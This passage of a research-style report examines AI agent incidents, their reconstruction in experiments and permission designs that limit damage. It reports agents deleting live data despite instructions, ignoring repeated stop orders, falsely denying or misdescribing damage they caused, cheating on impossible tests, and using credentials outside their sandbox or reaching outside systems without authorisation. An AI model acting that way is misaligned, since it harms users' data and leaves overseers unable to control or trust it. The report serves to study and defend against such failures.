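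That share is between the figures from the other two catalogues, but the count is hard to check. The study's three categories of harm contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218 rather than 188 or 344, and the study doesn't explain the difference. It describes the 188 cases as involving companies' live systems, but its examples range well beyond internal agents, including robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers, and a user whose coding agent moved money between their own cryptocurrency accounts.

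The results do agree with Wang and colleagues on deletion, which was the most common type of damage, accounting for 65 of the 137 incidents in the biggest category. Halamish and Tokarev think exposures and access problems are badly under-reported, because a company can fix them quietly or never notice them.

Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) and the rest of that series promote Agent Guardian, a product Cyera sells as a remedy. Many of the incidents have public sources, so Cyera's commercial interest doesn't discredit them. But it is a reason to be careful with the label "agent-inflicted damage", which can cover almost anything that goes wrong near an AI system.

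### Where the 88% figure comes from

Surveys suggest that incidents are far more common than any catalogue shows. The most quoted figure is that 88% of organisations had a confirmed or suspected security incident involving an AI agent within a year. Kodathala, for instance, cites this figure, crediting the news site Help Net Security, as evidence that agent failures are a real problem in business.

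The number comes from a survey for Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing AI agents. The polling company Opinion Matters questioned 750 senior technology managers, 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain, according to IT Brief UK's *Half of corporate AI agents running without oversight* (2026). Gravitee announced the result in a press release that also promotes its product for controlling agents.

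Because the question included "suspected" incidents, a manager who once worried about a leak, investigated and found nothing could truthfully answer yes. The release doesn't separate confirmed incidents from suspicions. Gravitee's examples of incidents also include agents that acted on outdated information, which many companies would regard as an ordinary mistake. A later version of the story, *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*, omits "suspected" and reports that more than 90% of healthcare organisations "have experienced" an incident.

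Other surveys give very different answers:

- VentureBeat asked about confirmed incidents and near-misses separately. It found that 18% of organisations had had a confirmed incident and another 36% had caught a problem before it did harm.
- The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) puts the share with an incident at 47%. The security company Zenity commissioned that survey.
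- Five days later, the same alliance published another survey, produced with Token Security, in which the share was 65%, according to Claw Times.
- AvePoint, which sells data management software, found 88.4%, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). AvePoint also surveyed 750 people, so its result is easy to confuse with Gravitee's, but it is a separate survey.

Two surveys from the same organisation in the same week differ by 18 percentage points, most likely because they used different definitions of an incident and different samples. Most of the sponsors sell protection against the problem they were measuring, so they benefit from a broad definition. The surveys still have some value because technology managers know about events that journalists haven't heard of. VentureBeat's 18% is the most informative figure because it separates confirmed incidents from the rest, although it doesn't show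 how serious they were.

If 88% of the 750 respondents to Gravitee's survey had an incident, that makes 660 organisations. Wang and colleagues found 72 real-world incidents with harm worldwide over almost two years. The difference is probably because most of the incidents the managers had in mind were minor and most never became public.

### Why internal incidents stay private

The best-known internal cases became public through people outside management. Leaks to journalists revealed the Meta and Cost Explorer incidents, and a security company found the screenshots. An incident is more likely to become public if it is dramatic, happens at a famous company or upsets someone with a contact in the press. A less dramatic failure, such as a payroll agent showing salaries to the wrong manager for an afternoon, is less likely to be reported.

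Companies that publish incident reports may take months to do so. Bouke describes an OpenAI agent that reached an Australian government statistics portal on June 18, 2026. OpenAI detected this on August 11 and disclosed it on September 24. Incident counts for recent months are therefore likely to rise as more reports appear.

Nobody can turn these counts into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents are running or how many tasks they carry out. Gravitee estimated in February 2026 that large American and British companies had 3 million agents. *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Gravitee's estimate was 7.2 million by June. The incidents that Wang and colleagues catalogued rose from about five a month in 2025 to about 14 a month in 2026. If the number of agents grew faster than that, the number of incidents per agent fell.

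The registry's raw shares can mislead about how much autonomy increases harm. Among its records of generative AI agents that acted, 54% of those with fully autonomous agents involved real harm, about seven times the 8% for simple assistants. But nearly all the records on assistants describe weaknesses or attacks that researchers reported before anyone was harmed. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted for this in the full registry, the shares for all levels of autonomy were between 34% and 45%.

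New AI laws will add little to the public record. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. The term covers deaths or injuries caused by losing control of a model or by somebody stealing or tampering with it. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The only other incident it covers is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

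The Cost Explorer outage and Meta's exposure both fall well short of these thresholds. Even the intrusion at Hugging Face is a borderline case, since nobody was hurt. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, shortens the deadline to 72 hours for large developers but, like California's law, concerns critical safety incidents. Neither law requires a retailer or bank that merely uses somebody else's model to report incidents. California also exempts incident reports from public records requests, so outsiders will see only anonymised summaries.

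Data-breach laws apply to many more companies, but internal exposures often fall outside them too. California's law covers specific kinds of information, such as a name together with a Social Security number or medical details. It also makes an exception when an employee obtains such information in good faith for the company's purposes and doesn't misuse it or pass it on. If Tom, the warehouse manager whose agent showed him his colleagues' pay, worked in California, his employer would probably have nothing to report, because the law doesn't cover pay.

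European and British law is stricter. It covers any personal data, and accidental access by the wrong person counts as a breach. Tom's employer in Leeds would have to keep an internal record of the breach and tell the regulator within 72 hours, unless the exposure was unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. A company could reasonably decide that the risk was unlikely if one manager saw the figures briefly. If it did notify the regulator, the notice wouldn't automatically become public. These laws don't apply if an agent takes down a service without affecting personal data.

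Even detailed public reports usually omit the details an engineer would most want. In nine of Bouke's 22 incidents, it is unclear from the published account whether the agent could have finished its task without exceeding its limits. None gives the number of forbidden actions the system blocked before one succeeded. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, it is unclear from the sources whether any safeguard worked. Kumar and colleagues also created a field for the access each agent's tools had, but it is "unknown" in all 487 records.

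## What makes an agent take the harmful step?

Researchers can fill some of these gaps by rebuilding an incident and letting an agent make the decision again. Wang and colleagues did this for 96 incidents from their catalogue, and for nearly all of them they also built a copy without the suspected cause. Agents in these rebuilds often did damage by carrying out the task because they didn't recognise a danger along the way. That explains many deletions, but it is a much weaker explanation for agents that carry on after an order to stop or use a password from outside their assigned area.

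### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The agent deleted the live database anyway, during a code freeze. This erased data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported, and Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

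In screenshots that Lemkin posted, the agent explained its actions by saying it had "panicked" and called them a "catastrophic failure of judgment", according to SFist (2025). It also told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data. According to the blogger Vanlightly, Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and got the data back.

So the agent was wrong about the one thing its user could check, and nobody can check whether it panicked. A model that has to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation, but it isn't a record of what led to the command. Wang and colleagues therefore ignored agents' accounts of their own actions. In their experiments, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the damage in its final message in 77 of the 136 sessions where it had caused damage.

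The agent's development work shared a database with the live site, so a change meant for one affected the other. Public reports suggest that this was also a cause, and researchers can test it.

### Removing the suspected cause

Wang and colleagues treat a report like this as a causal claim with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard, an action and a harm. In their version of the Replit incident, a user reports a broken search in a demonstration application, and the agent works on the code during a freeze. The hazard is a set of automated tests that use the live database. The tests recreate the table of executives each time they run, so an agent that runs them to check its repair wipes 1,206 live records. The project's README file mentions that the test and live versions share a database.

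The matched control has the same task, freeze and tests, but its tests create their tables in a temporary database. Both versions run offline on synthetic data. A current model decides what to do in each session, and a script then checks whether the live records are still in the database.

To make sure the comparison was fair, the researchers also ran two scripts before they tested any model. A reckless script had to cause harm in the incident version and never in the control, while a careful script had to cause none in either. A model from a different vendor than the builder's then checked that the builder hadn't added pressure, prohibitions or hints that weren't in the original report.

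The size of the hazard's effect on a given model is

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where h is the harm, H is the hazard and ¬H is its absence. In words, it is how much more often the model causes the harm when the hazard is there than when it isn't. The "do" means that the researchers insert or remove the hazard themselves. If they only observed real companies, those whose tests use a live database might be careless in other ways too, and nobody could tell which fault did the damage.

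In the Replit rebuild, the models wiped the live records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions. Sharing the database therefore raised the estimated chance of a deletion by roughly 50 percentage points.

That average covers models that behaved very differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in its six original sessions or in 60 repeats, so its estimate is 0 − 0 = 0. Even with 60 clean repeats, its true deletion rate could still be up to about 6%. The rebuild also doesn't show that a test run deleted Lemkin's data. Fortune reported that the original agent admitted to running unauthorised commands, and it may have reached the shared database in another way.

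### Which incidents happened again

Wang and colleagues made 108 rebuilds, at an average cost of $3.28 each, and ran five models three times in each version. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did harm in 18% of incident sessions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19%, GPT-5.6-sol in 25%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 31% and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 33%. No model exceeded 1% in the controls, so nearly all the harm came from the hazards rather than from the tasks alone.

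Wang and colleagues call 32 rebuilds "supported" because the difference from the control was too large to attribute to chance. Another 23 produced some harm but too little to rule out chance, two produced harm but had no control, and 51 produced none. In total, the five current models and original builds reproduced 57 of 108 incidents, or 53%. The study's headline figure is higher, at 89%, because the researchers then tried older models and revised some of the builds.

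Older or weaker models repeated 23 of the 51 incidents without any change to the rebuilt scenario, including one in which an agent sent a stranger $441,000 in cryptocurrency. These are probably mistakes that current models have mostly stopped making.

Twelve incidents, including a version of Amazon's Cost Explorer outage, did not recur with any model tested. Reports on such cases give the destructive command but little of the conversation that led to it, so the test builders had to guess the rest. The failure to reproduce the outage therefore supports neither Amazon's account nor the Financial Times's.

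Seven of the nine multi-agent rebuilds were supported. In this group, harm means an agent with special permissions acts for an outsider, a problem known as the confused deputy, which public records rarely document. In one rebuild, account balances left a shared workspace in 20 of 30 repeated sessions. Nine rebuilds are too few to rank teams of agents against single agents, especially since their hazards differ.

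Prompt injection was much less effective. Of 12 rebuilds of exploits and similar attacks on office and assistant agents, 11 caused no harm with the five models. Attackers had more success when they controlled a tool. Malicious or altered components caused harm in 49% to 73% of sessions, more than any other cause. In all 30 repeated sessions, GPT-5.6-luna sent mail through a server that secretly added a recipient. The agent had no obvious way to see the extra recipient, so better judgement would hardly have helped.

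Whether an agent did harm depended far more on the rebuild than on the model. Differences between rebuilds explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models 2%. All five models did harm in 18 rebuilds, and none did in 51. A better model may still do less harm, since this comparison covers only five fairly recent models. When Wang and colleagues later tested the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, it did harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 rebuilds it could complete, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five on the same rebuilds.

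### What the agents missed

To find out why agents took the harmful step, Wang and colleagues changed one thing at a time in the 7 to 11 rebuilds that each model had failed most reliably. The table shows the lowest and highest harm rates among the five models.

| What the researchers changed | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85–98% |
| Added a neutral note after each tool output | 83–98% |
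| Added a note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| Added a note that states the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to 62% for the others |
| Repeated the rule in the user's message | 67–80% |
| Made a safe method available | 67–100% |
| Named the safe method in the task | 17–60% |

The changes involving rules and safe methods ran only on rebuilds that had a rule or a safe method, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap between the two hazard notes is large. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, harm was still 58% when the note stated only the hazard. It nearly disappeared when the note also stated the consequence, for example that the tests drop the live database. The model could act on the danger once told about it, but often didn't work it out from the facts.

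This also explains why repeating a rule helped so little. An instruction to "make no changes" does little to stop an agent from running the tests if it treats running them as inspection rather than a change.

Such warnings can work as a safeguard only if somebody knows about the hazard in order to write them, and the researchers knew because they had built the hazard themselves.

In a second experiment, the researchers cut off 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times, first with nothing changed and then with one edit at a time. They counted what an edit changed as a cause if the edit at least halved the harm and a neutral note did not. This test identified a cause in 118 sessions. In 94 of those, the task had asked for the harmful step or the agent had never seen the hazard, and in 22 both were true.

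These 94 sessions are 80% of those with a known cause but only 45% of all 208. In another 42, the agent saw the hazard right before the harmful step and took the step anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash account for 37 of these. Another 14 were slips that the same model seldom repeated, and no cause was found for the remaining 34.

"Carelessness" fairly describes the 42 sessions, and it may fit some of the others. Wang and colleagues put a session under "never saw the hazard" when a warning fixed the problem, but the agent may already have had the information. In a separate review of 164 harmful sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, an earlier tool output had shown the hazard in 64, but the agents didn't identify it as a danger in any of the 164.

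In one reconstructed incident, an agent has to reorganise a folder of files stored in Apple's iCloud. iCloud can move a file off a computer and leave an empty placeholder. The agent copies the placeholders and deletes the originals, which destroys the documents. It could detect the problem from the file list, which shows sizes of zero bytes, but only if it checks why the files are empty. GPT-5.6-luna made this mistake in 28 of 30 repeated sessions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 didn't make it, so at least some newer models do notice the problem.

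### How closely the rebuilds match real agents

Nearly all of these sessions ran in simulated settings, using a simple agent program the researchers had written. The researchers also tested two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, on ten of the rebuilds about destructive actions, with approval prompts switched off. Each product did harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all three involving the iCloud files.

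The products offered little or no extra protection. Their rate of harm was much lower than the 25% and 19% that the same two models scored across all the rebuilds, but almost entirely because of which cases were chosen. On the same ten rebuilds, the researchers' own program did harm in 3 of 30 sessions with one model and 4 of 30 with the other. The one difference was in the Replit rebuild, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped the records in one of three sessions in the researchers' program but stopped to ask for permission in Claude Code.

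Reconstructed details are a bigger worry. Reports seldom include the model, its instructions or the earlier conversation, so the builders filled the gaps with neutral defaults. To test the effect, Wang and colleagues had another model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. Overall, harm occurred at nearly the same rate in both sets, in 11 of 30 sessions and 11 of 33. But the two versions matched on whether the harm happened again for only 6 of the 11 incidents. The averages are therefore much more trustworthy than the result for any one incident.

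In the rebuild of the GitHub screenshot leak, for example, neither product published any screenshots. Glow had got Claude Code to publish them, but with a different model and, apparently, an instruction to leave only one file in the project. A single instruction like that may determine whether an agent looks for somewhere else to put its screenshots.

### Losing an instruction

In some incidents the agent broke an explicit rule. One possible reason is that the rule was no longer in the text the model was reading. Meta's Summer Yue gave this explanation for the OpenClaw email deletions of February 2026.

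Yue first tried the OpenClaw agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well. According to a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Yue then told it to suggest what to archive or delete in the real inbox, and added "don’t action until I tell you to". Yue said the software shortened its working text only because the real inbox was so large. Wang and colleagues report a loss of more than 200 emails.

Missing information explains why the deletions started, but not why they continued after Yue told the agent to stop. In a screenshot that Willison describes, Yue orders the agent to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one labelled a "nuclear option". The messages may have waited in a queue until the agent finished its current run and so not reached the model in time, or they may have reached the model and it continued anyway.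 The screenshot doesn't show which happened, and the two problems need different fixes.

Leftover instructions are another possible cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that before the incident, Yue had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she found in the agent's files, but might have missed one.

Rebuilding the incident did little to explain it, because GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 30 repeated sessions. Models differ a good deal in how they treat rules. Across eight rebuilds of incidents in which an agent had broken an explicit rule, the two GPT models did no harm, while the other three models did harm in 23% to 30% of sessions.

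### Reaching outside a sandbox

Anthropic tests whether its models take advantage of a weak boundary. When it released Claude Mythos 5.2, it reported results from a deliberately weakened sandbox (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026). The new model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

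Later that month, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described an Anthropic evaluation that gives models routine tasks in weakened sandboxes and leaves something useful outside. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. The latest models misused what they found far less often, at rates between 0.6% and 1.6%, but the rate for Mythos 5 was 25.8%, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. These misuse rates count only use without reasonable authorisation, so they aren't directly comparable with the 3.1%.

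On either measure, misuse fell by a factor of more than ten between versions of one company's models, yet differences between models explain only 2% of the variation in the rebuilds. The most likely reason for the discrepancy is that these are different kinds of failure. An agent that finds a password outside its sandbox has some evidence that it has left its permitted area, and training can teach it what to do next. Training seems to help less when an agent doesn't realise anything is wrong.

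杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, reports that Anthropic cut how often the model reached outside its sandbox by 68% to 96% by describing the sandbox and its limits and telling the model to stop and report when it lacked permission. Repeating a rule in the rebuilds had much less effect, probably because those agents already had the rule but didn't know that their next step would break it.

Anthropic is testing its own models and hasn't fully worked out why the newer ones behave better. It reports that Mythos 5.2 writes that it suspects a test more often than other recent Claude models do. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary work, where the model doesn't suspect one.

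### Persisting with an impossible task

Agents have the most reason to go outside their permitted scope when they can't finish the task within it. In six of the 22 incidents Bouke audited, the task was impossible within the agent's scope, and in 13 the agent continued when it could have stopped. Bouke calculates from OpenAI's figures on the Hugging Face incident that unauthorised coordination was about 47 times as common on tasks the models had never solved as on tasks they had solved.

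A simple model shows why persistence is dangerous. Suppose that on each attempt an agent has a probability e of leaving its scope and a probability g of stopping safely. If the task is impossible and nothing else ends the run, the probability that the agent eventually leaves its scope is

e / (e + g)

With e and g both at 1%, 50% of runs end outside the permitted scope. Raising g to 9% reduces that to 10%, although the agent is still as likely to overstep on any given attempt. If both probabilities stay at 1%, limiting the agent to 20 attempts reduces the figure to about 17%. The formula assumes that the probabilities stay constant, which is doubtful for an agent that learns from each failure.

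Bouke splits e further into the chance that the agent tries something forbidden and the chance that its surroundings let it succeed. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the surroundings allowed it.

ImpossibleBench gives agents coding tasks whose tests contradict their specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Bouke reports that giving the agents a way to abort the task cut cheating from 54% to 9%. Another experiment, Missing Boundary, varied the pressure to succeed, the strength of the restrictions and the opportunity to cause harm over 1,800 runs. Agents caused effects outside their scope only when weakened restrictions coincided with an opportunity, not under pressure alone, and restoring the restriction stopped these effects.

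Most evaluations can't separate these factors. Of the 102 that Bouke examined, only 20 recorded both whether an agent overstepped and whether it stopped safely. In most of the others, an agent that recognised an impossible task and gave up could get the same score as one that ran out of attempts while still looking for a way around its limits.

Missing information and goal pursuit can also combine. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models therefore began with a false belief about their environment.

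Anthropic doesn't regard that as a full explanation. By late August, it had found three of the four incidents. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published that month, it attributed those three and a separate incident in British government testing partly to poor operational security. It also blamed "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

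In these cases, the agents were pursuing their assigned task. Anthropic reports a similar pattern from monitoring its models' use. The unwanted behaviour it describes occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs and was aimed at finishing the user's task, not at any independent goal. A model that concealed such a goal well enough would not appear in that count.

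## Which permission designs limit the damage, and what do they cost?

A company can't predict everything its agents will overlook, but it can decide what they can do. In nearly all the incidents Bouke audited, the agent's surroundings let it leave its scope, so there is plenty of room for improvement. Most of the designs are older than AI agents, and each deals with a different failure. They take up people's time and can stop an agent from finishing legitimate work.

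### Whose permissions count

The other designs depend on each agent having its own identity. If forty agents share one account, an administrator who wants to stop one of them has to stop all forty. Six government agencies from five countries recommend separate identities in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and systems to refuse any agent or key that isn't in a central register.

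An identity doesn't limit anything by itself. The shared agent office-agent had one, and it still gave Tom, the warehouse manager, his colleagues' salaries. To prevent that, a company can allow an action only if the agent and the person it is working for both have permission. The agent's rights for that job are then

P(agent) ∩ P(user)

The agent could then open the staff rota for Tom, but not the salary file. The agent's own permissions also limit what it can do. If Priya, who runs payroll, can delete the salary file but the agent can only read it, the agent can't delete it for her.

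To apply the rule, the file server must identify both the agent and the user. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends tokens that identify both, according to ADAPT's *Agentic AI will break security models built for human users*.

Limiting an agent to the permissions it shares with its user doesn't help when both have a permission that the task doesn't need. Kiro had the same rights as the engineer who ran it, so this rule alone would not have prevented the outage. The rule also fails if a system checks the wrong user's permissions. In the ServiceNow attack, an administrator had started the job, but the instructions came from someone else's ticket.

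### Credentials for one task

A narrower design adds the task as a third limit. In OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an employee's request creates a token tied to that employee, the running agent and the purpose of the job. The agent's software exchanges it for short-lived credentials, each for a particular system and action. The agent's rights become

P(agent) ∩ P(user) ∩ P(task)

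The last set is the hardest to define. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it in order to keep working. The company may allow payments to that vendor, and the amount may be within the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI's remedy is to require new permission for sensitive actions like this.

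Short credential lifetimes mainly help against theft and leftover access. A credential that expires after 30 minutes is useless to somebody who finds it in an error log the next day. Short lifetimes do much less to prevent mistakes, since the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's data in nine seconds.

OpenAI also advises companies not to give agents long-lived or shared credentials, in guidance published in August 2026. The advice is sound, and an incident from the month before supports it. OpenAI's own agents had used a shared credential to take over a package repository.

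### Keeping live systems out of reach

The most reliable way to stop an agent from deleting a live database is to give it no credential that works there. The agent develops and tests in a separate account with its own database, and a person or a controlled release process moves the finished change to the live system. Wang and colleagues recommend this separation to anyone who builds agents.

The control version of the Replit rebuild shows why this design works. The models were no more careful there, but the tests used a temporary database, so running them did no harm.

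Separation has to include backups and release pipelines. PocketOS lost its backups along with its live data, and an agent can reach live systems indirectly through a release pipeline.

Restricting permissions causes the most difficulty when something breaks, because an engineer can't let an agent freely inspect a live service to diagnose the fault. Read-only access is a reasonable compromise for many faults, but it doesn't protect confidential data, and a person still has to carry out the repair.

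### Checking actions outside the agent's machine

An agent that can run commands may be able to change the settings that restrict it. Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, which came out in July 2026, therefore makes permission decisions on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for.

When an employee sends a request, software on the employee's side adds a code computed from the message and a secret key. The gateway uses the same key to check the code. Each message also contains a number that works only once and a timestamp, which by default must be within 300 seconds of the gateway's clock. An attacker therefore can't record a genuine request and send it again later.

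Every tool call must cite the most recent verified message. The gateway looks up who sent that message and checks whether the sender's role allows the tool. It also checks how often the tool has run and details of the call, such as the file path, web address or recipient. If a document contains the text "the owner has approved this", the gateway still applies the permissions of the person who sent the verified message.

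With aiAuthZ in place, none of the dangerous calls in Kodathala's eight attacks went through on any of the 15 models. Kodathala concedes that this result is almost automatic, because the attackers weren't owners and the policy reserved those tools for owners. In a more informative comparison on nine cases from *Agents of Chaos*, the full design blocked all nine, while rules about file paths, recipients and other details blocked only four. In the other five, an outsider asked for something the owner could legitimately do, and a rule that doesn't check who is asking has to allow the request from both or refuse it from both.

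Kodathala built the gateway and wrote the simplified versions of its rivals, so the comparison is better evidence about the parts of the design than about competing products. The gateway covers only the calls that go through it. When Kodathala left the built-in file and command tools switched on in two agent programs, the model used those and never contacted the gateway. To prevent this, a company has to remove such tools, block every other network route or keep all the passwords on the gateway. Even then, aiAuthZ doesn't stop an agent from doing something destructive that its owner is allowed to do.

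### Checking tools and messages

Agents rely on a written description of what a tool does, and the tool's supplier can change that description after a company has approved the tool. A new description might include an instruction to send a password with every request. If the company's software records approvals only by tool name, the altered tool still counts as approved.

In a rebuild by Wang and colleagues, a tool that changed after approval caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name. It caused no harm in 16 sessions when the software compared a hash of the tool's description at every call. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a piece of text, and changing a single word produces a different one.

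Locking a tool's description to an approved version is one of the easiest defences, though somebody has to review each legitimate update. But a supplier can also change the tool's code without changing its description. Kodathala cites postmark-mcp, an email package that had 15 clean releases before one that sent users' emails elsewhere. To catch that, a company would have to lock the code version too, which isn't possible if the tool runs on the supplier's servers.

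Agents also need a way to verify who sent a message. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend mutual TLS, in which the programs at both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates. This would stop an outsider from posing as a colleague's agent, but it would not have stopped the OpenAI agent from accepting a "GO" from another agent, because that message did come from an agent. The receiver also has to check whether the sender is authorized to give approval.

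### Following the data

The GitHub screenshot leak got past permission checks because the agents were allowed both to read private projects and to create public repositories. Data-flow tracking connects the two actions by labeling each piece of data with its origin and sensitivity and keeping those labels attached from one tool call to the next. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) traces the idea to the Bell–LaPadula model, whose rules prevent information from moving to a lower security classification.

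A language model can mix anything it has read into anything it writes, so the cautious approach is to give its output every label from its input:

labels(output) = ∪ labels(inputs)

Data carries labels, and the software allows a transfer only if the destination may receive data with all of them. For example, a screenshot of a private billing page would be labeled "private", so the software would refuse to upload it to a public repository. The same method can stop an analysis from combining two customers' data when Stripe doesn't allow it.

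The drawback is that labels build up. An agent that reads one confidential file in the morning may not be able to email a supplier that afternoon, even about something unrelated. The company can start a new session for each job or let someone remove labels, but each removal could be a mistake.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the analyst from the Leeds example asks a finance agent to find out why the office overspent on travel in October, correct any misfiled expenses and email a summary to the company's travel agency. In a company that uses all of these designs, the job might go as follows.

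1. The analyst's software signs the request. The gateway checks the signature and confirms that it hasn't seen this message before.
2. The company issues a token for the task. It names the analyst and the agent, lists what the task needs and expires in 30 minutes.
3. The agent asks to read October's expenses for every office. The agent may read them all, but the analyst may read only those for Leeds, so the gateway allows only Leeds. It adds the database password itself, and the agent never sees it.
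4. The finance agent asks a second agent, which handles bookings, who took the late flights. The booking agent verifies the sender and the token, then returns only the Leeds bookings.
5. The records suggest that Leeds paid £6,000 for flights taken by Manchester staff. Moving the cost would change the accounts, so the gateway holds the correction until the analyst and a finance manager in Manchester have both approved it.
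6. The agent drafts an email to the travel agency that includes the travellers' names. The email tool's description matches the approved hash, but the names have an "internal" label from the expenses database. The gateway blocks the email, and the analyst removes the names and sends it.
7. The token expires. If the agent tries to continue the next morning, it needs a new one.

If the agent had misread the bookings and the flights belonged to Leeds, no automatic check in this chain would detect the error. The two people in step 5 might notice it, but only if they looked at the bookings themselves.

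### How the defences did in tests

Wang and colleagues tested defences on about half of their rebuilt incidents. The table adds up the results for the five main models.

| Defence | What it does | Sessions with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and labels | Gives the model a rule or marks text as untrusted | 26 of 198 (13%) |
| Tool-layer checks | Restricts tools with approved lists, narrow credentials or spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) |
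| User confirmation | Makes the agent wait for a simulated user's approval | 0 of 135 |
| Data-flow tracking | Blocks transfers based on where data came from, sometimes along with other defences | 0 of 141 |

Limits enforced by software worked better than limits given to the model as instructions. Instructions were especially ineffective with Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which account for 21 of the 26 harmful sessions in the first row.

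The exact rates are less reliable. Wang and colleagues tested each type of defence on a different set of incidents, and some of the rebuilt incidents caused no harm even without a defence. They also took the defences from incident reports or the vendors' own fixes, so many had been designed for the failure they were tested on. The two zero rates come from only about nine set-ups each, which every model ran at least three times.

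Attackers can also adapt to a known defence. When the researchers reworded attacks to get around one, the attacks again caused some of the harm it had prevented, mostly when the defence was a tool-layer check. Those checks often looked at the form of an action, and the reworded attacks did the same thing in a different form. Data-flow tracking resisted these attacks better, failing with only two of the five models. The researchers did not test user confirmation this way, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks.

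The defences affected how many tasks the agents finished, but the size of the effect is unclear. GPT-5.6-luna completed 94 of 234 tasks (40%) without a defence and 7 of 27 (26%) when a simulated user had to confirm its actions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent stopped at the confirmation step or that the user refused something the task needed. The other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without a defence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, finished 22 of 27 (81%) with confirmation and 134 of 234 (57%) without a defence.

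Asking for permission is unlikely to make a model better at its job. The tasks with and without confirmation were different, and those with it may have been easier for most models. The same problem affects GPT-5.6-luna's results with data-flow tracking (18 of 27) and tool-layer checks (57 of 120). The safest conclusion is that some models can finish far fewer tasks when they have to ask for confirmation, and that a company should measure the effect on its own tasks.

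### The people who approve

The simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for, and the simulation did not include fatigue, distraction or impatience. Goel warns of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them, but does not measure it. Goel rates human approval as the safest of the options but the worst for autonomy and speed.

Shopify reports that River makes roughly 100,000 tool calls a day. If a person took ten seconds to approve each one, the approvals would take about 280 hours a day, or the full working day of 35 people. If only one call in a hundred needed approval, they would take less than three hours. An approval step is therefore practical only for a small number of actions.

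The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners suggest requiring human approval for system resets, connections to outside networks, deletion of important records and other actions where a mistake could do serious damage. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when approval is necessary. Otherwise, an agent that fails to detect a danger won't request approval.

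Companies can handle the volume of requests partly by automating some approvals, as Kiro's list of trusted commands does for individual users. The six agencies suggest having several agents approve actions of moderate risk, and adding a person when the stakes are high. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes research into "oversight agents" that could take over some of the checking. Using agents as checkers would leave fewer requests for people to review, but agents that run on the same model, as Doug and Mira do, are likely to miss the same things.

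People can miss a danger for the same reason an agent does. Someone asked "Run the tests?" will probably say yes, because running tests is normal and the question doesn't mention the live database. An approval request should probably state the consequence, such as "The tests will delete live records", as the most effective warnings to agents do. But the software can include this only if it can work out the consequence in advance.

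Two-person sign-off helps if the second person checks independently. Suppose each person misses half of the harmful requests. If they check independently, only a quarter will get past both, but if the second trusts the first, half will. But a rule like Amazon's, which requires peer review for access to live systems, means that an engineer repairing a service at three in the morning needs a colleague who is awake and understands the problem.

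### The work of keeping permissions narrow

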